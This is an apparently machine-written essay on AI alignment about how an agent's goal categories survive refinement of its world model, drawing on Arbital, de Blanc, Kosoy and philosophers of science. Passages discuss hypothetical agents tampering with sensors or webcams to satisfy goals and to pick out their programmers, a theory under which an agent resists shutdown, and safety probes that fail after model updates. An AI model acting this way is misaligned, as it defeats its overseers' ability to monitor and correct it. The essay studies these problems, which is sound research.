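# Keeping or discarding high-level categories when an agent's model of the world is refined

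## What happens to an agent's categories when its model of the world is refined

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, whether a person or a computer program. To choose, it needs a model of the world that predicts what each action will lead to. The kinds of entities and states that the model uses to describe the world make up the agent's *ontology*. A nineteenth-century chemist's ontology, for example, included several dozen sorts of atom. An agent's goal often refers to things in its ontology. Someone who wants to make diamonds has a model that includes diamonds, and someone who wants other people to be happy has a model that includes people.

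One common change to an agent's model is *refinement*, in which the agent comes to describe the same world in smaller or more basic parts. For example, a chemist might learn that atoms have nuclei, and later that nuclei consist of protons and neutrons. A *high-level category* is a concept that the finer model does not treat as basic, such as "diamond" in a model that includes atoms, or "person" in a model where people consist of cells.

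The agent can drop such a category because nothing in the new model corresponds to it (*elimination*). It can keep the category by identifying it with some arrangement of entities in the new model (*retention*), as when the chemist decides that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. It can also replace the category with two or more that the old model did not distinguish (*splitting*). The choice would be largely a matter of convenience for an agent that only wanted to make predictions, but when the category is part of an agent's goal, the choice also determines what the agent will pursue from then on.

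Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a problem for agents that try to maximize a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function does too. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic in its model, which may not refer to them at all, and the agent has no obvious way to score a state. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

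One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects. An agent whose goal is to see a thermometer read 20 degrees could tamper with the thermometer. A goal about the room itself has to refer to something in the agent's model of the room, so revising the model can disrupt the goal.

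*Ontology identification* is the problem of making a goal refer to the same external things however the agent represents them. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes it as connecting ontologies to a system's goals so that a change of ontology does not change the goal's effect. He argues that the term covers a range of problems, and a change in the level of detail is only one of them. The old categories are most likely to survive this kind of change, since the new model still describes the same things and adds their parts.

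### The descriptive and the normative question

After an agent's model of the world is refined, there is a descriptive question about what in the new model, if anything, corresponds to an old category. Once the agent knows the answer, what it should value is a separate, normative question.

*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by John Wentworth, addresses the descriptive question, starting from the observation that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly. People see patterns of light and infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are *latent variables*, quantities in a model that nobody observes but that explain how observations are related. People want others, including strangers they will never meet, to be happy and not just appear so. Yet they do not care about molecules as such, and they had values long before anyone knew of quantum fields. The inputs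 to their values are therefore high-level things, some of which may not exist. A tree is a pattern that recurs in many places, so looking at one tree gives information about others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise this pattern, but there is probably no such pattern for ghosts.

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses the ghost example to show how much the descriptive answer leaves open. Demski imagines a person who tries to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of those ghosts. Then the person learns that there are no ghosts. They might drop the explanation and keep the values. They might drop every value they had explained this way, leaving physical pleasure, beauty and some dancing. Or they might go through the values one at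 a time and ask which they would have come to hold anyway. Their beliefs about ghosts would be the same in all three cases. Demski grants that there is little difficulty if the person already has a settled response to the news and trusts it. The hard case is a person who doesn't trust their first reaction and would want to think for a long time before calling it their values.

His other example, depression, falls between trees and ghosts. People speak of depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. Demski writes that many psychologists instead think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. A model built on that view could include all of these phenomena without a variable called "depression". Hardly anyone would conclude that depression had stopped mattering, but a helper using the finer model would still have to work out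 which changes in the linked phenomena count as relief. A helper who merely convinced the patient that the depression had gone would have failed.

An agent can learn exactly what the things it values are made of and still have to decide what to value. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gives the example of an agent that values persons and then learns that persons have brains, with regions that serve particular functions. The agent could now redefine "person" as a certain configuration of regions and abilities. Any such definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, which have many of the same parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if the anatomy is fully known, choosing a definition amounts to deciding how much chimpanzees matter, a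 decision the agent never had to make if it had only met humans and rocks. The entry calls redefining a goal's terms *rebinding*, and concludes that rebinding can decide a question of value even when it looks like a technical repair. Some philosophical proposals would answer such questions with a general rule, such as that value should by default pass from a thing to whatever it turns out to consist of.

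### Translating a goal into the new model

The simplest formal treatment, which is also de Blanc's, leaves the old utility function alone and translates the states that go into it. Let U be the old utility function, which takes a state of the old model and returns a number. Let φ (phi) be a *translation map*, a function that takes a state x of the new model and returns the state of the old model that x amounts to. The new score is then

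U_new(x) = U(φ(x)).

The agent describes a new state in its old vocabulary and applies the goal it always had.

The map runs from new states to old ones, even though the agent is moving from the old model to the new one, because an old state leaves out detail. For example, if the new model distinguishes two kinds of carbon, the old description "1,000 carbon atoms in a diamond lattice" fits 2^1000 new states (about 10^301), one for each way of distributing the two kinds over the 1,000 places. A map from old to new would have to pick one of these and leave the rest without a score. A map from new to old can send any number of new states to the same old one, so every new state gets a score.

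De Blanc allows φ to be probabilistic. It then returns a probability for each old state, and the new score is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(x) = Σ P(s | x) · U(s), summed over the old states s.

If φ matches a borderline state x to an old state worth 1,000 with probability 0.9, and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.1, then x scores 900. These probabilities can reflect how loosely the old categories fit x, even if the agent knows x in every detail.

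The formula uses a φ that has already been chosen. De Blanc computes φ from the structure of the two models by searching for the translation under which each best reproduces the other's predictions. One can also write φ by hand, and in a small case it is easy to see how much the result depends on it.

### A diamond of 1,000 atoms

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Atoms at the surface have fewer carbon neighbours, so they don't count. In the old model all carbon atoms are alike, and a diamond with 1,000 qualifying atoms scores 1,000.

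The finer model includes protons and neutrons. Every carbon nucleus has six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-13 has seven. CIAAW's *Carbon*, a reference page of the international commission on isotopic abundances and atomic weights, lists natural carbon as 98.84% to 99.04% carbon-12 and 0.96% to 1.16% carbon-13. The midpoints round to 98.9% and 1.1%. Carbon-14 occurs only in traces and can be left out. On average, the diamond has 989 interior atoms of carbon-12 and 11 of carbon-13.

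Under elimination, the agent reasons that its goal was about indivisible carbon atoms and that none exist, so every state scores 0. An agent that is certain of the new model then has no reason to prefer making a diamond to burning one. Under retention, "carbon atom" is identified as "nucleus with six protons", and the diamond still scores 1,000. Arbital's definition reflects this choice, since it allows any number of neutrons. Chemists made the same choice about the element when they learned of isotopes.

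A split that values only carbon-12 gives 989 if the four neighbours may be carbon of either kind. If the neighbours must also be carbon-12 and the isotopes are distributed at random, the probability that an atom and its four neighbours all qualify is 0.989^5, or about 0.946, so the diamond scores about 946. (The overlap between neighbourhoods does not affect the average.) Across the commission's range for carbon-12, this score varies from about 943 to 953. Under the stricter rule, each impurity lowers the score by nearly five times as much, because a single carbon-13 atom disqualifies itself and usually four others.

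These differences can change what the agent does. Suppose it can choose either the natural diamond or a slightly smaller one made of pure carbon-12, which has 960 interior atoms.

| How the agent reads "carbon" | Natural diamond | Pure carbon-12 diamond | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| Retention: any nucleus with six protons | 1,000 | 960 | natural |
| Split: carbon-12 counts, neighbours may be either kind | 989 | 960 | natural |
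| Split: carbon-12 counts, neighbours must be carbon-12 | 946 | 960 | pure |

The agent has the same physics in every row, so measuring the diamond further would not help it choose a row. Its old goal does not settle the choice either, because it fixed a value for "carbon" when the model could not distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-13. If each carbon-12 atom has a value a and each carbon-13 atom a value b, and the neighbours may be of either kind, the diamond is worth 989a + 11b. Retention sets both values to 1, elimination sets both to 0, and an agent might also set a to 1 and b to one half, for a score of 994.5. All of these settings except elimination extend the old goal.

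### Changes of representation without new physics

The discovery of neutrons is a clear example of the problem, but Arbital argues that anyone who really tried to build a diamond-making agent would meet it well before a revolution in physics. An agent with limited computing power cannot model the world atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would revise these descriptions whenever it found one that was more useful or needed less computation. If its utility function reads the quantity of diamond from a fixed place in the model, that place may hold something else after such a revision, even though the agent has learned nothing new about carbon.

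Trained neural networks reorganise themselves in this way. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that a network that already performs almost perfectly on its training data can contain two mechanisms, one that has memorised the data and one that generalises. If the generalising mechanism is more efficient, further training strengthens it and weakens the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that internal features in the language model Pythia-1B that had responded to particular words or word fragments developed into features for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

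Two studies from 2026 measured how this kind of change affects fixed probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open language models to detect properties such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without changing the probes. Storing the models' weights at lower precision had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common lightweight method, markedly reduced accuracy in about 43% of cases, and probes for personal information failed most often. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still encoded the distinction, but in a different way.

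Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training. He then ran the earlier and later versions of a network on the same inputs and fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between their activations. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases and needed no labelled examples. The repair has the form U(φ(x)), with the old probe as U and the affine map as φ.

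A probe is a tool for an outside observer, and neither study shows a network losing a goal of its own. The repair also required both versions of the network for comparison. It was an easy case in one respect, because the encoding had changed but the property to be detected had not, so the repaired probe could be checked against a known right answer. An agent that has just learned of carbon-13 has no such answer to check its translation against.

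## Idealised agents whose goals refer to an outdated physics

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It removes most difficulties other than the question of what the goal refers to. The agent has unlimited computing power, affects the world only through its actions, learns about the world only through its sensors, and faces no rivals that try to predict its behaviour. "Diamond" has a precise definition, so nobody disputes what the programmers want. The problem is still unsolved.

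According to Arbital, two obstacles remain. The programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of (the unknown substrate). Even if they know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know how the agent's model represents one (the unknown representation). The agent AIXI illustrates the unknown representation. The programmers of a modified version, AIXI-atomic, understand its representation completely, but it fails because they were wrong about the substrate.

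### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take AIXI's actions as input and predict the sensory data and rewards that will follow. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and a program loses its weight when its predictions fail. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight. No real computer could run it, because it considers infinitely many programs. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

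To make AIXI-tl pursue diamond instead of reward, someone would have to supply a rule that reads any of these programs and returns the amount of diamond an action will produce. The programs' outputs have a known meaning because they must match the data from AIXI's webcam, but nothing determines the format of a program's internal workings. One program might store a list of atoms and their positions while another stores a list of shapes and colours, and both might predict the same pixels.

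Arbital gives the extreme example of a program that predicts by simulating a large universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and sets out to predict AIXI's data. To get the amount of diamond from this program, a rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond. Even then, the rule would work only if the civilisation had already calculated how much diamond there was in AIXI's world.

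### AIXI-atomic

The entry on ontology identification, which Pärnpuu credits to Arbital's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, avoids this difficulty by restricting the hypotheses. AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, as a chemist who didn't know about nuclei might have described them. Every simulation represents an atom in the same format, as an object with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. To measure diamond, the agent counts the objects numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The programmers can write this rule once and apply it to every hypothesis.

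The example makes two further simplifying assumptions. First, the simulations include enough ad hoc rules to reproduce everything the programmers have observed, because classical physics alone gets some everyday facts wrong. It predicts, for example, that a hot object will radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Second, each simulated universe contains a single computer of unlimited power, which runs the agent. The agent knows a simple function that converts the simulated light reaching its webcam into predicted pixels.

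AIXI-atomic starts with a probability for each atomic universe and revises these probabilities as data arrive. To evaluate an action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would contain over some period if it took that action and kept choosing in the same way afterwards. It then averages these amounts, weighted by the probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest average.

Suppose AIXI-atomic runs in our universe and sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus or a quantum field, but classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the data is therefore a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. A physicist would reject this because a quantum universe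 without the computer is a much simpler explanation, but that explanation isn't among AIXI-atomic's hypotheses.

The agent then tries to make diamond in the outer universe. On its hypothesis, the diamonds in our jewellery shops are only data in the outer computer, and its rule doesn't count them. Arbital doesn't predict how the agent would behave. The agent might try to influence whoever built the outer computer, but it would have no reason to make diamonds here unless that led to more diamond outside.

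Programmers today could use quantum fields instead of classical atoms. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. If so, an agent that can only model universes made of quantum fields could fail in the same way.

### Zero probability and constant utility

AIXI-atomic seems to have a perfectly good goal and a false belief about physics. Arbital points out that it behaves exactly like an agent with true beliefs and a strange goal. Let A be the set of atomic worlds and Q the set of quark worlds. One agent considers both kinds possible, but gives every outcome in a quark world the same utility c. Its expected utility for a plan a is

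E(a) = Σ P(w) · U(w, a) + c · P(Q), summed over the worlds w in A.

Another agent gives the quark worlds zero probability. Its probabilities for the atomic worlds must add up to 1, so it divides each of them by P(A):

E₀(a) = Σ P(w) · U(w, a) / P(A), summed over the same worlds.

It follows that E(a) = P(A) · E₀(a) + c · P(Q). The agent's plans can't change which physics is true, so P(A) and P(Q) are the same for every plan. Multiplying every score by the same positive number and then adding the same constant doesn't change their order, so both agents choose the same plan. Asking them what they believe wouldn't distinguish them, because answering is also an action and both would choose the same answer. AIXI-atomic is therefore equivalent to an agent that accepts modern physics but cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon. Arbital compares this attitude to people's distress at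 the thought that everything is mere atoms.

An agent like this can base its choices on worlds it considers extremely unlikely. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99.9999% to quark worlds and the remaining millionth to atomic worlds in which an outer computer simulates what we see. It can either build a factory that makes 20 tonnes of diamond, or about 10^30 carbon atoms, or broadcast a signal. In the atomic worlds, it expects the factory to produce no diamond outside the simulation, but it expects the signal to lead to 1,000 atoms of diamond there, perhaps because the computer's owners respond to it.

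| How the agent treats quark worlds | Factory | Signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.999999, every outcome scores 0 | 0 | 0.001 | signal |
| Probability 0.999999, every outcome scores 500 | 499.9995 | 500.0005 | signal |
| Probability 0 | 0 | 1,000 | signal |
| Probability 1, every outcome scores 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| Probability 0.999999, carbon is any nucleus with six protons | about 10^30 | 0.001 | factory |

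The first three rows follow from the equations. The choice would be the same even if the atomic worlds had a probability of one in a trillion, because neither action is better in the quark worlds. The fourth row shows full elimination, where the agent is certain of the new physics.

An agent that learns from evidence will rarely become completely certain of a new physics. If it drops "carbon" from its description of the likely worlds but keeps its utility function unchanged, it will usually still assign some probability to worlds where the old category applies. Whenever it can find an action that makes a difference in those worlds, it will choose its actions for their effects there. Eliminating the category is therefore more dangerous than the case of the indifferent agent suggests. An agent that was expected to stop pursuing diamond when it learned about quarks could instead spend all its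 resources on signals to an imaginary computer.

### Sensory goals and fixed ontologies

AIXI's own goal doesn't have this problem, since the reward it seeks is part of its input. AIXI could likewise be told to seek pictures of diamonds, but it could then tamper with its sensors, as with de Blanc's thermometer. According to Arbital, it would probably build another machine that takes control of AIXI's webcam and shows it the pictures. In episode 14 of Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that goals of this kind also leave out anything the agent doesn't observe.

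Another proposal is to let the agent build any model, but require it to judge every outcome in the concepts it started with. AIXI-atomic shows what can happen if the agent must also explain its observations in those concepts. If it can explain them in other ways, it needs a way to translate each new model into the old concepts, so the original problem remains.

The agent could perhaps learn the map along with the physics, by treating each hypothesis as a physical theory plus a map from its states to the things the agent values. Kosoy and Appel explain why this is risky in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Suppose the agent values paperclips and prefers simple hypotheses. The condition "all the paperclips are red" is extremely complicated to state in terms of quantum fields, but it takes only a few more bits once a hypothesis includes a map from fields to paperclips. The agent will then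 take seriously the hypothesis that the strength of electromagnetism changes when all the paperclips are red, since it is hardly more complex than ordinary physics.

Kosoy gave Filan a similar example in which someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. "All pixels are black" is a simple condition for an agent that describes the world through its camera, so the agent might suspect that the laws of physics are different under the towel. Physicists would dismiss this because nothing in physics gives one camera a special role.

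### Preferences over events

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions the assumption that a utility function must take complete states of the physical world as its input. If those states consist of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which agents assign probabilities and utilities to events.

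An event can be anything the agent is able to think about, such as "there is a diamond in this box". The theory doesn't need complete worlds, and it allows that one could always describe an event in more detail. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. The agent's utilities do have to be consistent with one another. If X and Y cannot both happen, then

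U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The utility of "X or Y" is thus an average of the two utilities, weighted by how likely each event is. This applies directly to the diamond with 1,000 interior atoms. Suppose the event "there is a carbon atom at this place in the diamond" has a utility of 1. The agent learns about isotopes and divides the event into carbon-12, with probability 0.989 and utility a, and carbon-13, with probability 0.011 and utility b. If the original event keeps its utility, then

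0.989a + 0.011b = 1.

Retention satisfies this equation, with a and b both equal to 1. Elimination sets both to 0 and violates it. A split that values only carbon-12 is allowed, but a must then be about 1.011 to offset the worthless carbon-13. The equation has infinitely many other solutions, and the theory doesn't determine which to use. The theory also doesn't require the original event to keep its utility when the agent acquires new concepts, so an agent that decided carbon had been worthless all along could consistently set all three utilities to 0.

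An agent that evaluates events can also have goals that no program could compute from a complete history of the world. In one of Demski's examples, an agent gets 10 points if it ever pushes a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program reading an endless history without a push can never return −10, because a push might still come later. An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can lower with each day that passes without a push.

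In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agrees that utility functions over physical states have a real problem when the agent's ontology changes, but she sees only a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change the propositions' utilities, and it would include proofs that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. Demski hopes to get much of this from logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them. Kosoy isn't convinced that he has shown this would work, or that agents need goals like the one about the button.

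### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, keeps the utility function but defines it over computations instead of physical objects. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent that is unsure about part of the world can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

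In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes the entire universe from the outside rather than starting from the agent's own sensors. It relates physical states to the outputs of computer programs. One hypothesis can describe physical states in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields. For each hypothesis, the agent uses what Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe is running.

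An agent can judge whether a program is running by asking whether the universe would look different if the program had a different output. Consider a program that returns 0 or 1. If the universe would look the same either way, the agent has no grounds for concluding that the program is running. If the universe could never look the same in both cases, the program is certainly running. For a case in between, suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the output were 1, and with probability 0.3 if it were 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.4.

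A diamond maximiser of this kind values runs of a program that simulates the physics in which its programmers defined "diamond". When its model of the world changes from atoms to quarks, it has to work out again what the universe is computing, but its goal stays the same. Kosoy and Appel formally describe an agent that values gliders, which are small moving patterns in the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent can value gliders wherever the universe computes such a grid, whatever the universe is made of.

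The theory thus favours keeping high-level categories from the start. Filan asked Kosoy whether an agent could want chairs if physics is classical but sofas if it turns out to be quantum. She replied that in some sense it could not, because the theory treats a thing and a simulation of it as the same. For the same reason, the agent cannot distinguish a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. AIXI-atomic places no value on simulated diamonds, but Kosoy's agent values them as much as physical ones. If simulated diamonds were easier to make, it might fill the world with computers. Kosoy accepts that some people will object to this treatment of simulations, though others may find it liberating.

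It is also unclear whether an ordinary diamond would count. Suppose the programmers defined "diamond" in a simulation of classical atoms, whose rules real carbon follows only approximately. The theory's definition for goals about unobserved states requires the universe to run the program that calculates each state from the one before, and a real diamond may not be running the programmers' outdated version. If it isn't, the agent would have reason to make simulated diamonds but not real ones.

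Kosoy is more concerned about a constraint called the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make an outcome worse. This follows from how the theory handles refinement. However detailed the agent's physics is, a finer description might reveal further programs running on a smaller scale. So although the agent can be sure that a program is running, it can never rule one out. It plans for the worst case, in which a program it dislikes runs whatever it does, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent that program.

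Such an agent can't prefer that a simulation of a suffering person not run. If it is selfish, its own death has to be the worst possible outcome, so it would be harder to persuade to shut down. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, and note that people can imagine worlds so bad that not existing would be better. They considered a technical change that would remove the constraint, but it would break the rule that describing the same world in more detail can only add to what the agent knows about the programs running there. They think the most likely explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists, but they also consider that the theory may be wrong or its consequences correct.

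### Goals specified indirectly

All of these agents have a goal written in terms of a particular model or program. Programmers could instead tell an agent to ask them whenever it is unsure how to apply its goal. According to Arbital, the agent would then have to find the programmers. If its definition describes them as made of carbon atoms, but its new model contains only quantum fields, the agent has the same problem with "programmer" that it had with "diamond".

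A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that indirect goals don't work like this. The proposals the commenter knows of define the agent's behaviour in terms of its perceptions, without identifying a programmer in a fixed ontology. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is can use the same method again after its model of physics changes. The commenter thinks the agent's beliefs about programmers would more likely adjust automatically and even help it choose a new physics, since an agent that talks to its programmers every day has good evidence against any theory in which they couldn't exist.

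Six months later, the commenter added that the problem seemed to be an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond, although everyone agrees this is hopeless for realistic goals. The commenter said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have raised the same objection independently.

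The objection is a convincing criticism of using AIXI-atomic as a guide to real systems. A network that learns from examples has no fixed table in which carbon is number 6, and it never has to explain quantum experiments in terms of classical atoms. But learning doesn't remove the need to connect a goal to a new model. If the agent identifies its programmers by what appears on a particular webcam, it can tamper with the webcam to get the answers it wants. Arbital replies that if the agent's definition is general enough to work with a different webcam, the agent again has to locate the programmers in each new model.

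Demski similarly argues in his 2021 essay on *The Pointers Problem* that even if someone could extract a person's values exactly, an AI with a different ontology would not automatically know how to act on them. The commenter also grants that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the real world, but expects the agent to find them mostly through ordinary learning. Other researchers would rather give the agent an explicit procedure, such as searching each new model for something that matches a description of diamond or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

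## Philosophical tests for eliminating or keeping a category

An agent that searches a new model for diamond needs a standard for deciding whether it has found any. Philosophers of science have proposed several while studying what happens to an old theory's terms when a more basic theory explains the same phenomena. They were thinking of scientists rather than agents with fixed goals, but an agent can apply the same tests to its old beliefs about diamond.

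### Bridge laws

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) sets two formal conditions for reducing one theory to another. The first, connectability, requires additional assumptions that link any term the new theory lacks to the new theory's vocabulary. Philosophers often call these assumptions *bridge laws*. The second, derivability, requires the old theory's laws to follow logically from the new theory and the bridge laws.

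Nagel's main example is temperature, which de Blanc's agent wanted to control. For a fixed quantity of an ideal gas, the Boyle-Charles law relates pressure p, volume V and absolute temperature T:

pV = kT, where k is a constant.

If the gas consists of tiny elastic molecules that obey Newton's laws, then with some statistical assumptions it follows that

pV = 2E/3, where E measures the molecules' kinetic energy.

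The second equation can't imply the first on its own, because Newton's mechanics has no term for temperature. With the bridge law 2E/3 = kT, the first equation follows. An agent that accepts this bridge law can keep controlling temperature in a world of molecules.

For diamond, the bridge law would identify a carbon atom with a nucleus containing six protons, together with its electrons. Modern physics can then explain why carbon forms four bonds, since bonding depends mostly on the electrons. But a nineteenth-century chemist also believed that all carbon atoms weigh the same, which doesn't follow from modern physics because it is false.

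A bridge law may also hold in only one direction. Nagel notes that the new term then can't simply replace the old one. For example, every diamond lattice of carbon-12 is diamond, but diamond can also contain carbon-13. An agent that replaced "carbon" with "carbon-12" on this basis would drop carbon-13 from its goal without having decided to.

A bridge law could be true by the meanings of the words, by convention or as a matter of fact. Nagel argues that the law linking temperature to the energy of molecules isn't true by meaning, since people who say that milk is at 10 °C usually mean nothing about molecules. He thinks whether it is a convention or a fact depends on how one presents the theory. Physicists can test the law if they can calculate the molecules' energy from other measurements. Otherwise, it works as a convention. This difference affects an agent's goal, because evidence can correct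 a factual link, but an agent that adopts a convention about "diamond" is choosing what to value.

Redefining the old word doesn't avoid the problem. Nagel points out that if "temperature" now means molecular energy, someone still has to show that the state people used to measure with thermometers is temperature in the new sense. Likewise, an agent that redefines "diamond" has to check that the new definition picks out the stones it valued before.

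Nagel also stresses that whether one theory reduces to another depends on the date of each theory. Thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics of the twentieth century, but not to the mechanics of 1700. An agent that has only partly worked out its new physics may therefore find no bridge law for diamond and eliminate the category too early.

### From retention to replacement

Strict derivation is rare because most old theories are partly false. Even the Boyle-Charles law fails for real gases near the point where they liquefy. The philosophers Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle therefore developed a test that allows degrees of success. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, describes the result as a continuum from strong to weak reduction, without bridge laws.

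On this account, scientists start with the new theory and add simplifying assumptions, such as that all speeds are low. From these they derive an image of the old theory, which is a set of claims in the new vocabulary with roughly the same structure. If the image closely matches the old theory, scientists can identify the old categories with their counterparts in the image, as they identified light with electromagnetic waves. If the match is poor, as with caloric, the new theory replaces both the old theory and its categories. Paul Churchland argued that everyday psychology would match neuroscience poorly, so beliefs and desires might turn out not to exist.

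Diamond falls near the retention end of the continuum. Modern physics contradicts the old belief that atoms are indivisible, but it reproduces the old account of how carbon bonds and burns. It also gives nearly the same answer about weight, since about 99% of carbon atoms have the same mass. There is no agreed point on the continuum where retention stops. Bickle tried to make the comparison more exact by representing theories as sets of mathematical models, but even an exact measure of similarity would not settle how much similarity a category needs to survive. The test also compares whole theories, but an agent's theory might be mostly false and still be right about the one thing the agent values.

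### The nearest thing that fits

David Lewis's account applies to individual terms. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder. The guests know nothing about X, Y and Z except what the story says. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, they must conclude that these three are X, Y and Z.

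Lewis thinks scientific terms work in the same way. A theory gives each of its new terms a role, and the term names whatever fills that role. The argument for carbon would be:

1. A carbon atom is whatever fills the carbon role in the old theory.
2. Atoms with six protons fill that role.
3. Therefore, carbon atoms are atoms with six protons.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argues that the bridge law follows from the premises, so scientists who accept the premises must also accept the identification.

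The second premise is usually false as it stands, because no real thing has every property that an old theory describes. Likewise, if Lewis's detective had said that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story would be true of nobody, but the guests would still know whom he meant. Lewis therefore lets a term name the thing that comes nearest to filling the role, as long as it is near enough and nothing else is equally near. He calls the idea of a near-realisation "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

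Carbon shows why the analysis matters. Suppose the old theory consisted of five claims.

| Old claim about carbon atoms | Any atom with six protons | Carbon-12 only |
|---|---|---|
| Each can bond to four others | true | true |
| They burn to carbon dioxide | true | true |
| They all weigh the same | false | true |
| Natural diamond without impurities contains nothing else | true | false |
| They have no parts | false | false |

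Each candidate satisfies three claims, so they tie. Giving credit for partial truth doesn't break the tie, because the same small share of carbon-13 causes the error in both columns. Under the 1972 rule, "carbon atom" would then name nothing, and an agent following it would eliminate diamond because it had found two good candidates for the term. The agent could break the tie by giving more weight to the claims its goal relied on, but Lewis's account doesn't provide these weights.

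Lewis later preferred to call a term with two equally good candidates ambiguous, at least in some cases (*Reduction of Mind*, 1994). He also accepted that there is no definite answer to how good a candidate has to be. For example, he thought it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air" names oxygen or nothing.

Repeated revisions also raise the question of which version of a theory should define a term. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis considers the latest version and the version that introduced the term, and finds drawbacks to both. If an agent compares each new model only with the previous one, small changes can accumulate. If every revision preserved 90% of the remaining claims about diamond, only about 35% would be left after ten revisions, although each step would have seemed close enough. An agent that always compared new models with its first one would notice the drift,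 but it would have to remember that first model and judge new physics by an increasingly outdated account.

### Terms with two equally good candidates

Hartry Field's 1973 paper *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* treats such ties as a normal result of scientific change. His example is "mass" as Newton's followers used it. In relativity there are two candidates. Proper mass, or rest mass, is the same however fast an object moves. Relativistic mass increases with speed. If m is the proper mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, the relativistic mass is

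M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

a formula that also appears in Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*. Newtonians believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that an object's mass doesn't depend on who measures it, which is true only of proper mass. According to Field, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is no fact about which of the two they meant. The word partially referred to both.

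Field counts an old sentence as true if it is true under both readings and false if it is false under both. "Of two objects moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum" is true. "An object's mass never changes with its speed" is neither true nor false.

Suppose an agent wants as much mass as possible and can have either a 10 kg object at rest or an object with a proper mass of 9 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light. The moving object has a relativistic mass of 11.25 kg. The agent should choose the object at rest if "mass" means proper mass, and the moving object if it means relativistic mass. Learning more physics won't help it decide which meaning to use.

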